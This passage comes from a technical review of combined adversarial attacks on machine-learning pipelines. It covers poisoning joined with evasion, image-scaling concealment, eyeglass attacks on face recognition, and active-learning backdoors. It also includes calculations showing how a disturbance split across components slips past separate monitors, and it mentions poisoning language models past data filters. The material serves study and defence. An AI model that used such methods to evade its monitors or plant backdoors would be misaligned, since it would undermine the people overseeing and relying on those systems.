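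Xiao and colleagues point out that when the labels come from antivirus software, the attacker has to design files that the software will label as she intends. In a combined attack, the same files must also meet the requirements from clustering and feature selection, and still be working programs. The more components a file has to influence, the fewer suitable files there are likely to be.

A later component may also undo an earlier disturbance. The example assumes that the analyst follows the majority. If she examines five random files from the merged cluster, she has about a 70% chance of seeing at least one malicious file, but under the majority rule she will still label the cluster harmless about 94% of the time. If a single malicious file makes her look more closely, however, she may split the cluster and remove the effect of the bridge.

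Some systems have a component that could do this automatically. The malware system that Biggio and colleagues adapted for their 2013 experiment clustered files in two stages, coarse and then fine, to help generate signatures of malicious network traffic. They simplified the system and attacked only the coarse stage. The fine stage might have separated the groups that their bridges joined, or it might have passed the error on to the signatures. Redundant features can also limit the damage, because dropping *f* changes little if another feature identifies the family equally well.

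Damping can come from a step that adjusts to the attack. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues wrote their attack as a problem with two objectives, because the poison affects both the training and the choice of λ, the strength of the penalty:

$$\min_{\lambda} \; L(D_{\text{val}}, w^*) \quad \text{and} \quad \max_{D_p} \; A(D_{\text{target}}, w^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_{w} \; L(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p, \lambda, w)$$

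The defender chooses λ to reduce the loss *L* on her trusted examples *D*<sub>val</sub>, while the attacker chooses her poisoned points *D*<sub>p</sub> to increase her own objective *A* on the cases she targets. Both *L* and *A* depend on the weights *w*\* that training produces from the poisoned data. The rise in λ described earlier is the defender's response to the attack, and it offsets part of the damage. In neural networks, the poison could affect the later layers more strongly, and giving each layer its own λ could help limit this.

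Adding up the damage measured on each component in isolation can overestimate the damage to the whole pipeline if later steps compensate for earlier disturbances, and underestimate it if later steps amplify those disturbances.

Finally, the attacker has to know a lot about the pipeline. Roli and colleagues define her knowledge separately for each design step, so for a combined attack she needs to know enough about every step she relies on. For example, the order of the steps matters. If the company selects features before clustering, using labels from antivirus engines, the bridge doesn't affect the selection, and the share stays at 77% even after the attacker adds her 24 carriers.

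She also needs the right thresholds and a good estimate of the data. If the cut-off for *f* is 35% instead of 40%, she needs 35 carriers along with the bridge, so her 24 are too few. They will also fail at the original cut-off if the second malicious cluster has 60 files instead of 40, because the share is then 60 of 124, or 48%. Some algorithms are hard to predict even for an attacker who knows them. Biggio and colleagues note that k-means depends so much on its starting points that it is hard to predict how its output will change when the data change.

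Trial and error is unlikely to make up for an attacker's lack of knowledge. On a dataset about employee resignations, Zhu and colleagues tested all 5,619 possible patterns of which values go missing from a column, tuning each to do the most harm. Of these, 4,885 lowered the AUC by less than 0.08, and only 16 lowered it by 0.24 or more.

But an approximate copy of the pipeline may be enough to find the harmful patterns. The researchers searched for patterns on a simpler, faster pipeline and then applied them to two automated data-cleaning systems. The resulting AUC differed by less than 0.01 from the AUC they got by searching on the real system. On a set of 3.2 million mortgage applications, they searched a 1% sample in under 20 minutes and found errors that lowered the AUC on the full data by more than 0.15. They estimated that searching the full data would take 17.8 hours.

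These searches relied on the company's access to real training data and its ability to measure the final damage after every attempt. An outside attacker would have to build a copy of the system from similar files and guess the thresholds. This worked against a single component in the PDF experiments, but errors in the copy could add up along a longer pipeline, and an attack that depends on several near-ties can tolerate only small errors.

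## Combined attacks that have been demonstrated

Researchers have built several attacks that disturb a learning system at more than one point. Most of them work on images, and the systems they attack have fewer steps than the malware pipeline. In many experiments the attacker knows the whole system, so she does not have to guess any thresholds.

### Poisoning a network and altering its input

An attacker who wants a neural network to misjudge a particular picture can alter either the picture or the network. A large change to the picture may be visible, and a large change to the network may cause errors on other pictures. In *A Tale of Evil Twins*, Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019) studied an attacker who makes a small change to each. The attacker poisons a ready-made network that the victim then uses, and later submits the altered picture. This is a combined attack only in a loose sense, because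 both changes act on the same classifier, but the experiment directly measured how the two changes interact.

The attacker solves

$$\min_{x,\theta}\; \ell(x;\theta) + \lambda\,\ell_f(x) + \nu\,\ell_s(\theta)$$

where *x* is the altered picture and θ stands for the parameters of the poisoned network. The loss ℓ is small when the network puts *x* in the class she wants. The term ℓ<sub>f</sub> measures how far the picture has moved from the original, and ℓ<sub>s</sub> measures how often the network now classifies other pictures differently. She sets λ and ν according to which side effect worries her more.

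The best picture and the best network depend on each other, so the attacker alternates between them. She first holds the network fixed and changes the picture in small steps. Then she holds the picture fixed and retrains the network on the original data mixed with copies of the picture that carry her chosen label. This usually takes fewer than 20 rounds.

Pang and colleagues tested the attack on four sets of images: small photos of everyday objects, a 20-class subset of ImageNet, pictures of skin lesions, and pictures of traffic signs. They took 1,000 pictures from each set and chose a random target class for each one. For comparison, they ran evasion alone, which changes only the picture, and poisoning alone, which changes only the network.

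On traffic signs, poisoning a network until it was 90% confident in the wrong class for a target picture lowered its accuracy on other pictures by 0.27%. This drop was about half as large when the attacker also changed the target picture by 5% of the amount that evasion alone needed.

On skin lesions, the researchers capped each side effect at 0.2, on a scale where 1 is the side effect of a successful single attack. Under this cap, average confidence in the wrong class was about 0.25 with evasion alone, about 0.4 with poisoning alone, and more than 0.8 with the joint attack. If the confidence without any attack is *c*, the single attacks add 0.25 − *c* and 0.4 − *c*, and the joint attack adds at least 0.8 − *c*. The interaction effect is therefore at least 0.15 + *c*.

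Pang and colleagues explain this with geometry. Suppose the picture is a point at a distance *h* from the boundary of the target class. Evasion alone moves the point across the boundary. Poisoning alone pushes the boundary out in a bulge of height *h* until it covers the point, and every other picture inside the bulge changes class too. If the attacker moves the point a fraction *z* of the way, the bulge only has to be (1 − *z*)*h* high. They treat the bulge as the cap of a sphere with as many dimensions as the picture has values, and prove that its volume *V* satisfies

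$$\frac{1 - V\big((1-z)h\big)/V(h)}{z} > 1 \quad \text{for every } 0 < z < 1$$

The attacker always removes a larger share of the side effects than the share of the distance she travels. For a shallow cap in three dimensions, halving the height cuts the volume to about a quarter. In 50 dimensions, reducing the height by only 5% removes about 73% of the volume. Real pictures have thousands of values, so the formula predicts that the same small step would remove nearly all the side effects. The researchers measured a reduction of only half, so the argument explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

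Evidence is mixed on whether combining attacks makes them harder to detect. On the ImageNet pictures, a check for unusual inputs caught 17% of the attacks that used poisoning alone, and a check for unusual models caught 63%. When the attacker shifted some of the change to the picture, the input check caught 53% and the model check 44%. If the two checks miss attacks independently and the defender reacts to either one, the defender catches 69% of the poisoning-only attacks and 74% of the combined ones, so combining the attacks would not have helped the attacker hide. On the small photos, though, the attacker found a balance between poisoning and changing the picture at which none of three detectors caught more than 43% of the attacks.

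Pang and colleagues applied the joint attack to backdoors, where it outperformed an existing method, TrojanNN. TrojanNN designs the trigger first and then retrains the network to respond to it, while the new version alternates between the two steps. Both versions change the trigger and the network, so the comparison isolates the benefit of planning the changes together. On traffic signs, with triggers of the same size and transparency, joint planning raised the success rate by 39 percentage points.

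They then had the attacker also minimise the signs that two backdoor detectors look for. NeuralCleanse searches a network for a class that a small patch can reach unusually easily, and raises an alarm at an anomaly score of 2. In one test on traffic signs, joint planning lowered that score by more than 2. STRIP blends each incoming picture with clean ones and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously constant. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, fell by more than 0.3. A detector that combined the two methods did only slightly better than STRIP alone, but the attacker had already planned against both methods.

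Retraining the network on altered pictures, a common defence against evasion, also gave little protection against the joint attack. After this retraining, ordinary evasion succeeded less than 40% of the time on pictures of skin lesions, while the joint attack succeeded almost 80% of the time with changes to the picture at most a thirtieth as large.

### Hiding poison in the scaling step

Most image classifiers accept only pictures of a fixed size, so the system shrinks each picture first. Common scaling algorithms give some pixels much more influence than others. For example, an algorithm can shrink a picture from 256 × 256 pixels to 32 × 32 by keeping one pixel from each 8 × 8 block. An attacker who changes only the kept pixels controls the whole small picture, while the large one looks almost unchanged. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020) traced the weakness to the way these algorithms combine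 dropping pixels with averaging neighbouring ones.

To hide a target picture *T* inside a source picture *S*, the attacker looks for the smallest change Δ that solves

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \lVert \Delta \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \text{scale}(S + \Delta) - T \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The constraint means that no pixel of the shrunken picture may differ from *T* by more than ε.

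Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, used image-scaling attacks to hide poisoned training data. Their attacker disturbs two components, scaling and classifier training. She designs the poison first and then hides it, rather than optimising the two parts together.

One experiment tested two kinds of poisoning on a network trained with 40,000 small photos enlarged to 256 × 256 pixels. In one kind, a backdoor, the attacker put a black square in the corner of some training pictures and changed their labels to a target class. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the network assigned almost every test picture with the square to that class, and its accuracy on normal pictures hardly changed. Hiding the square with a scaling attack did not change the success rate.

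The other poisoning attack left the labels correct. The attacker blends a faint copy of one particular dog into many pictures of cats so that the classifier mistakes that dog for a cat. The dog would normally be visible in the training pictures, but the scaling attack hides it until the system shrinks them. In tests with 50 random pairs of classes, hiding the blended image this way lowered the success rate only slightly.

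The scaling attack therefore makes the poison harder to see but doesn't add to the damage, so the interaction effect on end-to-end damage is about zero. An attacker who controls the picture at the time of use may need only the scaling attack, because she can make the picture shrink to one of any class she likes. Poison is more useful when she doesn't control the picture, for example when the system will photograph a road sign that carries her trigger.

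The concealment has limits. Quiring and Rieck judged it from example pictures, and the hidden square still left some unusual noise in the corner. Hiding the trigger also doesn't hide a wrong label, so a reviewer might wonder why a picture of a ship is labeled "horse". A defender who inspects the pictures after scaling sees the poison as plainly as if the attacker had never hidden it.

The two existing detectors shrank each picture, enlarged it again and compared the result with the original. The first compared how many pixels had each brightness, and the second compared where those pixels lay. Both failed on the backdoor because the square was so small. On the pictures with the blended dog, the first detector caught 94.5% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the second caught 48.2%. Quiring and Rieck then designed an adaptive attack that matched the brightness of the hidden picture to that of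 the visible one. Both detectors caught far fewer of these pictures, and the poison was only slightly less successful.

Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) proposed better detectors in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*. The attacker has to place her pixels at regular intervals because those are the ones the scaling algorithm reads. One group of detectors checks the picture's frequency spectrum for the peaks that this pattern produces. A defender who knows the scaling settings can calculate where the peaks will be. Another group uses neighbouring pixels to repair each pixel that the algorithm reads, then measures how much the picture changes.

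The detectors were tested on larger photos from ImageNet, half of them attacked and half normal, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Each detector was set to a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

| What the attacker hides | Best frequency check | Best pixel-repair check | Older brightness check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A completely different picture | 100% | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| A faint copy of another picture | 99.7% | 93.5% | 92.5% |
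| A small black square | 89.8% | 76.4% | 50.4% |

At these false-alarm rates, the frequency check's accuracy of 89.8% means it caught about 81% of the pictures with a hidden square, and the repair check's accuracy of 76.4% means it caught about 54%. The frequency check's accuracy also varied with the shape of the trigger, and was 93.0% for a circle and 78.8% for a rainbow-coloured box.

An attacker who adapts can get past the frequency check, but the repair checks hold up better, so Quiring and colleagues recommend using both kinds. If the trigger is small, an adaptive attacker might leave the defender with only the repair check, but even that could expose a poisoned collection. If it caught 54% of the 2,000 poisoned pictures in a training set of 40,000, the share of pictures flagged would rise from about 0.9% to 3.6%. Hiding the poison from people leaves a trace in the scaling step that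 visible poison would not.

A defender can also prevent scaling attacks by using an algorithm that gives every pixel equal weight. Quiring and colleagues describe such defences as provably effective, but the defences don't reveal that anyone has tampered with the data.

That protection covers the scaling step but not weaknesses in the classifier behind it. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) designed an evasion attack that needs only the system's final decisions. It searches for a picture that exploits the scaling algorithm, any defence around it and the classifier together. Most existing scaling defences were ineffective against it, probably because the attacker only needs to hide a small change that misleads the classifier, rather than a whole new picture. Standard attacks of this kind also worked significantly better when they exploited the scaling step.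 Gao and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a commercial image-analysis service.

### Fooling a face detector and a feature extractor

A face-recognition system uses a detector to find a face in a picture and a feature extractor to turn the face into a list of numbers, which the system compares with stored lists. In *Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components*, Singh, Kakizaki and Araki (2023) attacked both components with patterned eyeglass frames.

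Large frames give an impersonator more space for a misleading pattern, but they also hide part of her face. If the detector no longer finds a face, the picture never reaches the matching step and the impersonation fails. She therefore minimises a combined loss,

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{det}} + L_{\text{match}}$$

Here *L*<sub>det</sub> falls as the detector becomes more confident that it has found a face, and *L*<sub>match</sub> falls as her features approach the victim's. The constant α sets the weight given to detection. She changes the pattern in small steps that reduce the sum.

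For one person, the detector's confidence was 0.83 without frames, 0.54 with large frames in a random pattern, and 0.87 with the optimised pattern. The impersonation got past the whole system every time for four of the five people tested, and two-thirds of the time for the fifth.

In another version, the attacker wants the system to find her face but not recognise it, because some systems raise an alarm when they find no face. This alarm is a simple component monitor, and the attacker avoids triggering it by making the detector more confident. The attack worked for all five people. In a third version, thin frames hid the attacker from both components. They lowered the detector's confidence from 0.74–0.87 to 0.39–0.55, and Singh and colleagues again reported complete success.

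An attack on only one component always fooled that component but fooled the other less than half the time, so Singh and colleagues put its success against the whole system below 50%. That comparison is fair for impersonation, which requires both components to respond as the attacker wants, but less fair for an attacker who only wants to avoid recognition. The researchers themselves point out that such an attacker needs to fool only one component if the system has no alarm for missing faces. An attack that always fools one component should then always succeed, but their figure seems to count only attacks that fool both.

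The experiment was small, with five photos of each person for each attack, and the attacker knew the whole system. Her changes were also large, with a pattern that could use the full range of pixel values, and the feature extractor failed every time. The researchers did not measure whether a detector of adversarial patterns would have flagged the frames, but they suggested training one on these attacks.

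### Getting chosen pictures selected, labelled and learned

Some deployed systems keep learning through active learning, in which the system selects the new examples for which its predictions are least certain, sends them to human annotators and retrains on their labels. *Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) demonstrates an attack on all three steps from outside the system.

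Suppose a website uses such a system to block racist advertisements. An attacker uploads harmless ads that contain a faint pattern. The system selects them for labelling, the annotators mark them as acceptable, and the classifier learns to associate the pattern with acceptable ads. The attacker then adds the pattern to a racist ad, and the classifier lets it through.

The pattern has to make the system unsure, or nobody will label the ad. A common measure of this is the margin, the difference between the classifier's two highest confidences:

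$$\text{margin}(x) = \text{conf}_1(x) - \text{conf}_2(x)$$

The system is likely to select a picture with confidences of 0.45 and 0.40, where the margin is 0.05, but it ignores one with confidences of 0.95 and 0.02, where the margin is 0.93. The pattern must also be too faint for annotators to notice but strong enough for the classifier to learn.

Optimising for only one of these goals did not work, so the attacker trains a generator, a model that produces patterns, to pursue two of them together. The generator receives a penalty for patterns that are too strong or too weak. For patterns of acceptable strength, the penalty grows with the margin. An attacker who sees only the final label treats a wrong label as a sign that the classifier is unsure. She doesn't optimise the effect on training directly, but puts the same pattern in every picture so that the classifier can learn it. She can make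 the pattern brighter when she uses it later, because no annotator is looking then.

After retraining, the classifier put more than 90% of pictures with the pattern in the attacker's class and was as accurate as before on normal pictures. On ImageNet, this took poisoned pictures equal to less than 0.1% of the real training samples. The researchers also sent 1,000 pictures, some with the pattern and some without, to human workers through Amazon SageMaker. Every picture with the pattern passed the selection step. Of these, 98.1% received the label the attacker wanted, and 99.1% of the clean pictures were labeled correctly.

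This is the closest of these experiments to the 2013 conjecture. An outsider disturbed three successive steps, the labels and the accuracy looked normal, and the system still failed completely on the cases she targeted. But the damage came from a design assumption rather than from small errors that added up. The designers had assumed that a picture the classifier is unsure about is safe to learn from if its label is correct. Each step worked as intended, with the selection step picking such pictures and the annotators labelling them correctly.

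Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues did not compare how easily a defender could spot this attack and a simpler one. They argued that filtering out unusual examples would be a poor defence because active learning depends on them. In a brief test, a more robust training method did not stop the attack. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities (2025)* revisited backdoors in active learning and called for threat models that include the selection step.

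### Attacks that help each other

An attacker can also use the result of one attack to improve another. In *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four such pairs, all meant to infer private information, on trained image classifiers. In membership inference, attackers try to find out whether a particular picture was in the training data. In property inference, they try to estimate what share of the training data had some property, and in attribute inference, they try to infer a hidden attribute of one picture.

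| Main attack | Supporting attack | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Property inference | 50.0% | 89.4% |
| Membership inference, using similar data | Adversarial examples | 66.4% | 85.1% |
| Property inference | Adversarial examples | 89.0% | 96.0% |
| Membership inference, using part of the training data | Property inference | 63.1% | 66.9% |

To use adversarial examples for membership inference, the attacker measures how much she has to change each picture before the classifier gives a different answer. This distance tends to differ between pictures the classifier was trained on and pictures it wasn't, so she adds it to her other evidence. These results are for one type of network on one set of photos.

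The gains from combining attacks varied widely. On one type of network, an attacker who used property inference to correct a bias in her training data raised the accuracy of attribute inference from the level of random guessing to 89.4%. On another type, where the bias had done less harm, the same correction raised accuracy only from 91.1% to 92.9%.

The study supports the idea that attacks can amplify each other, but provides little evidence about the conjecture's claim of stealth. The attacker only queries or inspects a finished model and never disturbs its training. Each of the four pairs also targets a single model rather than several components of a pipeline.

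AI agents raise a similar concern. Their skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, can look harmless individually but become dangerous when combined. According to *Scan Before You Install* (2026), most scanners check skills one at a time.

### Comparison with the 2013 conjecture

The table compares these attacks with the three claims of the conjecture.

| Attack | What the attacker disturbs | Slight at each point? | Severe damage? | Harder to spot? |
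|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | One classifier and its input | Yes, by accuracy and size of change | Yes, on chosen pictures | Mixed for single pictures, yes for backdoors |
| Quiring and Rieck | Scaling and training | Mostly, by accuracy and appearance | Yes, but poison alone does as much | Yes to the eye, but later checks catch many |
| Gao and colleagues | Scaling and the classifier's decision | Only the input changes | Easier evasion | Most scaling defences fail |
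| Singh and colleagues | Face detector and feature extractor | No, the extractor fails | Yes, for five people | Not measured |
| Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues | Selection, labelling and training | Yes, by labels and accuracy | Yes, on pictures with the pattern | Not compared with a single attack |
| Liu and colleagues | One finished model | Does not apply | More private information leaks | Not measured |

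This table uses a weaker standard for "slight" than a full test of the conjecture would need. Most of the experiments measured a drop in accuracy or the size of a change to a picture, and did not compare the disturbance at each component with the normal variation between batches of data. Pang and colleagues came closest to a fair test of stealth, because they compared detection rates for attacks that made the network equally confident in the wrong class.

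No published experiment appears to have carried out the combined attack that Roli and colleagues proposed on clustering, feature selection and classifier training. The closest work on feature selection targets that step alone. *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) found that ordinary outlier checks easily defeat common poisoning attacks on methods such as LASSO. The study then changed the attacker's objective so that the attack could trade some strength for a lower risk of detection.

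## Why separate checks can miss a combined attack

A company that monitors its pipeline will probably check each component separately. It might track the number of clusters, the selected features and the classifier's error, and investigate when any one of them changes too much. Roli and colleagues suspected that a combined attack could get past these checks. A small calculation shows how much an attacker can gain by spreading the disturbance across components, and how much of that gain the defender can undo.

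### Three monitors and a divided attack

Suppose three component monitors each give every new batch of data a score. Without an attack, the scores are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The company accepts false alarms on 1% of ordinary batches. If all three monitors use the same threshold *t*, then

$$\Phi(t)^3 = 0.99 \quad \text{and so} \quad t \approx 2.71$$

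where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal score stays below *t*.

An attack that adds 4.5 to one score will trigger that score's monitor unless chance lowers the score by at least 1.79, so the company catches the attack about 96% of the time. If the attacker instead adds 1.5 to each score, each monitor has only an 11% chance of raising an alarm, and the chance that at least one does is about 30%.

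A joint monitor can add the three scores. Their sum has a standard deviation of √3, or 1.73, so a false-alarm rate of 1% requires a threshold of 4.03. The divided attack raises the sum by 4.5, so the joint monitor catches it about 61% of the time. But it also catches the concentrated attack only 61% of the time, because the sum includes the random variation of the two components that the attacker left alone.

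| Monitor | 4.5 in one component | 1.5 in each component |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | 96% | 30% |
| Sum of the scores | 61% | 61% |
| Sum of the squared scores | 92% | 33% |
| Separate thresholds and the sum | At least 94% | At least 51% |

Every row allows false alarms on at most 1% of batches. In the last row, the separate thresholds and the sum each get half of that allowance, which raises the thresholds to 2.94 and 4.46. Compared with separate thresholds alone, the company loses about two percentage points against the concentrated attack and gains at least 20 against the divided one. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (2010), a theoretical study of weak signals among many measurements, similarly combines two tests and divides the false alarms between them to cover signals ranging from concentrated to widely spread.

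Real scores are rarely independent. If many programmers switch to a new compiler, the change could affect the clusters, the selected features and the classifier's error at once. Suppose every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5. The standard deviation of the sum rises to 2.45 and its threshold to 5.70, and the joint monitor catches the divided attack only about 31% of the time. Separate thresholds of 2.71 catch it about 24% of the time. Adding the scores helps much less in this case because a small shift in every component looks like the changes that ordinary data produce.

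Dividing the attack further also helps the attacker. With nine independent monitors and a shift of 0.5 in each, separate thresholds catch about 5% of attacks, and a threshold on the sum catches about 20%.

The calculation assumes that the attacker can divide a disturbance without losing its effect. In a real pipeline, the damage may depend on which components she disturbs as well as on the total disturbance. In the invented example with 4,000 files, she stayed below both alarm thresholds only because one bridge file greatly reduced the number of other files she needed.

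### A detector that combines two signals

To add up scores from different components, the company has to put them on a common scale, because a change of two clusters and a change of two features are not equally unusual. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, solved a similar problem for a detector of evasion attacks on image classifiers. They rank each new score among scores from clean pictures and convert the rank to the matching standard normal value. For example, a score higher than 97.7% of the clean scores becomes 2.

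One detector uses two signals from inside a single neural network. The first shows whether the intermediate layers are consistent with the last layer, and the second shows whether the network's answer becomes unstable when the picture changes slightly. The detector converts each signal's score, then squares and adds the results, so an unusually low score also counts as suspicious.

On small photos, the detector was nearly perfect against AutoAttack, a widely used set of strong attacks, with an AUC of 0.9999. On Square Attack, which only queries the classifier, the combined score had an AUC of 0.960, lower than the 0.975 of the instability signal alone. The layer signal alone had an AUC of only 0.854, and adding it diluted the stronger signal, as the sum does in the three-monitor example.

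Yun and colleagues then gave an adaptive attacker full knowledge of the classifier and the detector. She changed each picture to cause a wrong answer while keeping the combined score low. With false alarms on 5% of clean pictures, she failed at one or both goals on only 20.7% to 23.4% of the pictures that the classifier had originally got right. When false alarms were allowed on 25% of clean pictures, she failed on 44.5% to 54.3%.

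In almost all of 1,000 test pictures, the attacker's two aims conflicted, because the change that most encouraged a wrong answer worked against hiding from the layer signal. This made the attack harder, but it still succeeded on more than three-quarters of the pictures at the lower false-alarm rate. A pipeline attacker may have more difficulty meeting both aims, because she cannot follow a gradient through a clustering step that changes abruptly.

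Replacing the classifier with one trained on altered pictures raised the attacker's failure rate to between 93.3% and 93.6%, at a 5% false alarm rate. But the new classifier also raised a rival detector's result from 19.5% to 93.2%, at a 25% false alarm rate, so most of the improvement probably came from the stronger classifier. A joint monitor works better when the component behind it is also hard to attack.

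The detector also needs a current sample of clean data. When the pictures changed for innocent reasons, a threshold based on the old pictures could cause too many false alarms. Recalibrating on clean pictures of the new kind brought the false alarm rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%, close to the 5% target. In a malware pipeline, however, the company would recalibrate on new files, which may include the attacker's.

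### When the baseline contains poison

Suppose a monitor counts the new files each day that have a certain rare feature. The count normally averages 10 with a standard deviation of 4, and the alarm threshold is three standard deviations above the average, at 22. If an attacker submits 8 such files every day while the company is measuring this baseline, the average becomes 18 and the threshold 30. Later, on a day with 10 legitimate files, she can submit 20 of her own without exceeding the threshold, compared with 12 before. The monitor works as designed, but its baseline includes the attacker's files.

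Several defences against poisoned regression have this weakness. Regression predicts a number, such as the interest rate on a loan, and these defences fit a model to all the data before deciding which points look wrong. In their work on stealthy poisoning, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues let the attacker choose her points *D*<sub>p</sub> to solve

$$\max_{D_p}\; \alpha\,L(D_{\text{val}}, w^*) - (1-\alpha)\,R(D_p)$$

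Here *L* is the poisoned model's error on clean data and *R* is the risk of detection. When α is 1, the attacker cares only about damage, and when α is 0.1, she cares mostly about staying hidden.

To estimate *R*, the attacker takes the regression line fitted to clean data and makes two copies, one shifted up and the other down by the typical size of a prediction error. *R* is low when her points lie close to either copy, where they look like ordinary data a little above or below the original line.

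The researchers compared the model's error under each defence with its error under no defence, using four datasets on loans, heart disease, house prices and appliance energy use. At α = 0.1, most of the defences increased the error. Even when the attacker made no attempt to hide, some defences helped only while the poison was below about 15% of the data.

One defence, TRIM, repeatedly searches for the subset of points that a model can fit best and discards the rest. On a synthetic dataset, it began to fail when the poison exceeded about 24%, even though the researchers had given it the exact number of poisoned points. By then the poison had pulled the fitted line so far that genuine points could have larger errors than poisoned ones, so TRIM discarded the genuine points.

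A small trusted dataset helped. DUTI, which looks for training points with a large influence on the error on trusted data, did well on every dataset except house prices. The researchers' own defence, BayesClean, needs no trusted data. It estimates the uncertainty of each prediction and rejects points that are too far from the prediction given that uncertainty. Poison that conflicts with genuine data increases the uncertainty, so BayesClean is less likely to reject good points. It did better than most other defences when the poison exceeded 20% to 30%. Neural networks were harder to protect, and BayesClean sometimes increased their error too.

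Those experiments used large shares of poisoned data, so they are weaker evidence about an attacker with only 25 files in 4,000. Such an attacker cannot move a baseline very far unless it depends on only a few cases.

### Averages that hide a small group

A monitor with a clean baseline can still miss an attack if it tracks an average. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a neural network to identify vehicles from about 9,600 sound recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. Relabeling 48 truck recordings as "car" made the network mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, on average over three training runs, but overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

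If a class makes up a share β of the data, even failing on every member of that class lowers overall accuracy by at most

$$\Delta_{\text{accuracy}} \le \beta$$

provided that the other classes are unaffected and the test data have the same mix. This holds for any model and any attack, including the loss of the malware family in the 4,000-file example.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The training data contained only about 182 truck recordings, so the 48 changed labels were 26% of the class. The strongest version of the attack supposedly changed 192 truck labels, which is more than the training data contained. Misidentifying 95.7% of the trucks should have lowered overall accuracy by up to 2.6 percentage points, but the reported accuracy did not fall. Perhaps the clean network already misidentified many trucks as something other than cars. The bound is arithmetic and does not depend on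 these results.

Dahme also tested a backdoor, adding a small white square to the spectrograms (pictures of the sound) of the relabelled recordings. The study then assessed which controls would catch each attack:

| Control | Changed labels | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | No | No |
| Results for each class | Yes | No |
| Fingerprints of the label files | Yes | Partly |
| Fingerprints of the spectrograms | Yes | Yes |
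| Signed files at every stage | Yes | Yes |
| Check for unusual features | Partly | Yes |
| People looking at the spectrograms | Partly | Yes |

The table is based on an expert's judgement, not on tests, and parts of it are doubtful. According to the text, no single control catches both attacks, but the table lists two that do. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that changes when anyone alters the file. Changing a label does not alter the spectrogram, so a fingerprint of the spectrogram alone could not reveal the change. In the backdoor experiment, the network mistook 94.9% of trucks for cars even without the white square, which a check on each class would have shown.

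The table's "no" for that check is correct for a more typical backdoor. As *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) points out, a model with such a backdoor has low error on clean test data, so checking those data class by class would not reveal the backdoor.

### Alarms that nobody compares

Different teams may be responsible for clustering, feature selection and training. If each team investigates only the scores above its own threshold, the company loses the evidence a joint monitor needs. A score of 1.5 or more occurs by chance in about one batch in 15, so no team would spend much time on it. But if the scores are independent, all three will be that high by chance in only about one batch in 3,350.

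The teams would have to share their scores, since a list of alarms would contain nothing to compare. They would also have to record which batch each score came from, because a bridge file might disturb the clusters on Monday, while the feature list changes only when the company retrains on Friday.

Checking components together can also expose an attacker who uses one disturbance to hide another. For example, image-scaling attacks hid data poisoning from people but left traces in the scaling step.

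### Filtering files one at a time

A company can also try to remove poison before any component learns from it. Most filters judge each item separately, although poisoning usually works through many items together. *TraceGuard* (2026) argues that filters for image-text pairs have this weakness. Each poisoned pair can look clean because its effect depends on how many others share its pattern and how strongly they influence training together. *TraceGuard* proposes checking whether several features of the data agree in how they rank the samples. The 24 files in the malware example would be difficult to filter out for the same reason, as each is a plausible harmless program and only their number matters.

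Filters for text have also done badly. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a collection of mathematics problems, then tested three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. The best reached an F1 score of 0.378 out of 1 and missed most of them.

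In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) designed poison for language models. It survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. The researchers say that even a defender who knows exactly how the attacker inserted the poison cannot filter it out. They recommend also checking the model itself, by examining its internals and auditing it after training.

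Filtering worked better in an experiment on malware. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, studied a detector that keeps learning from a stream of new files. The attacker altered malicious Windows programs without breaking them, either by adding entries to the list of outside functions a program uses or by inserting whole sections copied from harmless programs. She planned the changes on a substitute detector trained on public data.

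The defender's filter had three models, which looked at a file's byte statistics, its text and libraries, and its structure. A file could enter the training data only if all three models agreed. The defender had trained the filter on separate files, so poison in the stream could not affect its baseline. For the heaviest attack, which added eight list entries and eight sections, the results were:

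| Model | Poisoned files caught |
|---|---|
| Byte statistics | 25.0% |
| Text and libraries | 18.4% |
| Structure | 94.2% |
| Any of the three | 95.6% |

The structure model alone caught nearly all the files that the three models caught together. If the three had missed files independently, together they would have caught 96.5%, so even independent models could not have added much. This matches the three-monitor example with a concentrated attack, where separate thresholds do well. The researchers did not test an attacker who kept her changes small in all three models.

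The filter accepted 84.5% of the clean data and rejected the rest. Dolejš and colleagues cite an estimate that about 560,000 new malware samples appear every day. If a company received all of them and its filter had the same error rate, it would have to discard about 87,000 genuine samples a day or send them to analysts.

The attack that added the least poison to the training data did the most harm. It added two list entries to each program and labeled the programs "harmless", which reduced the share of malware that the detector caught from 94.7% to 86.0%. The heavier attacks left that share at 93% or more. The researchers say the structure model can easily detect changes to the list, but they give a filtering rate only for the heaviest attack.

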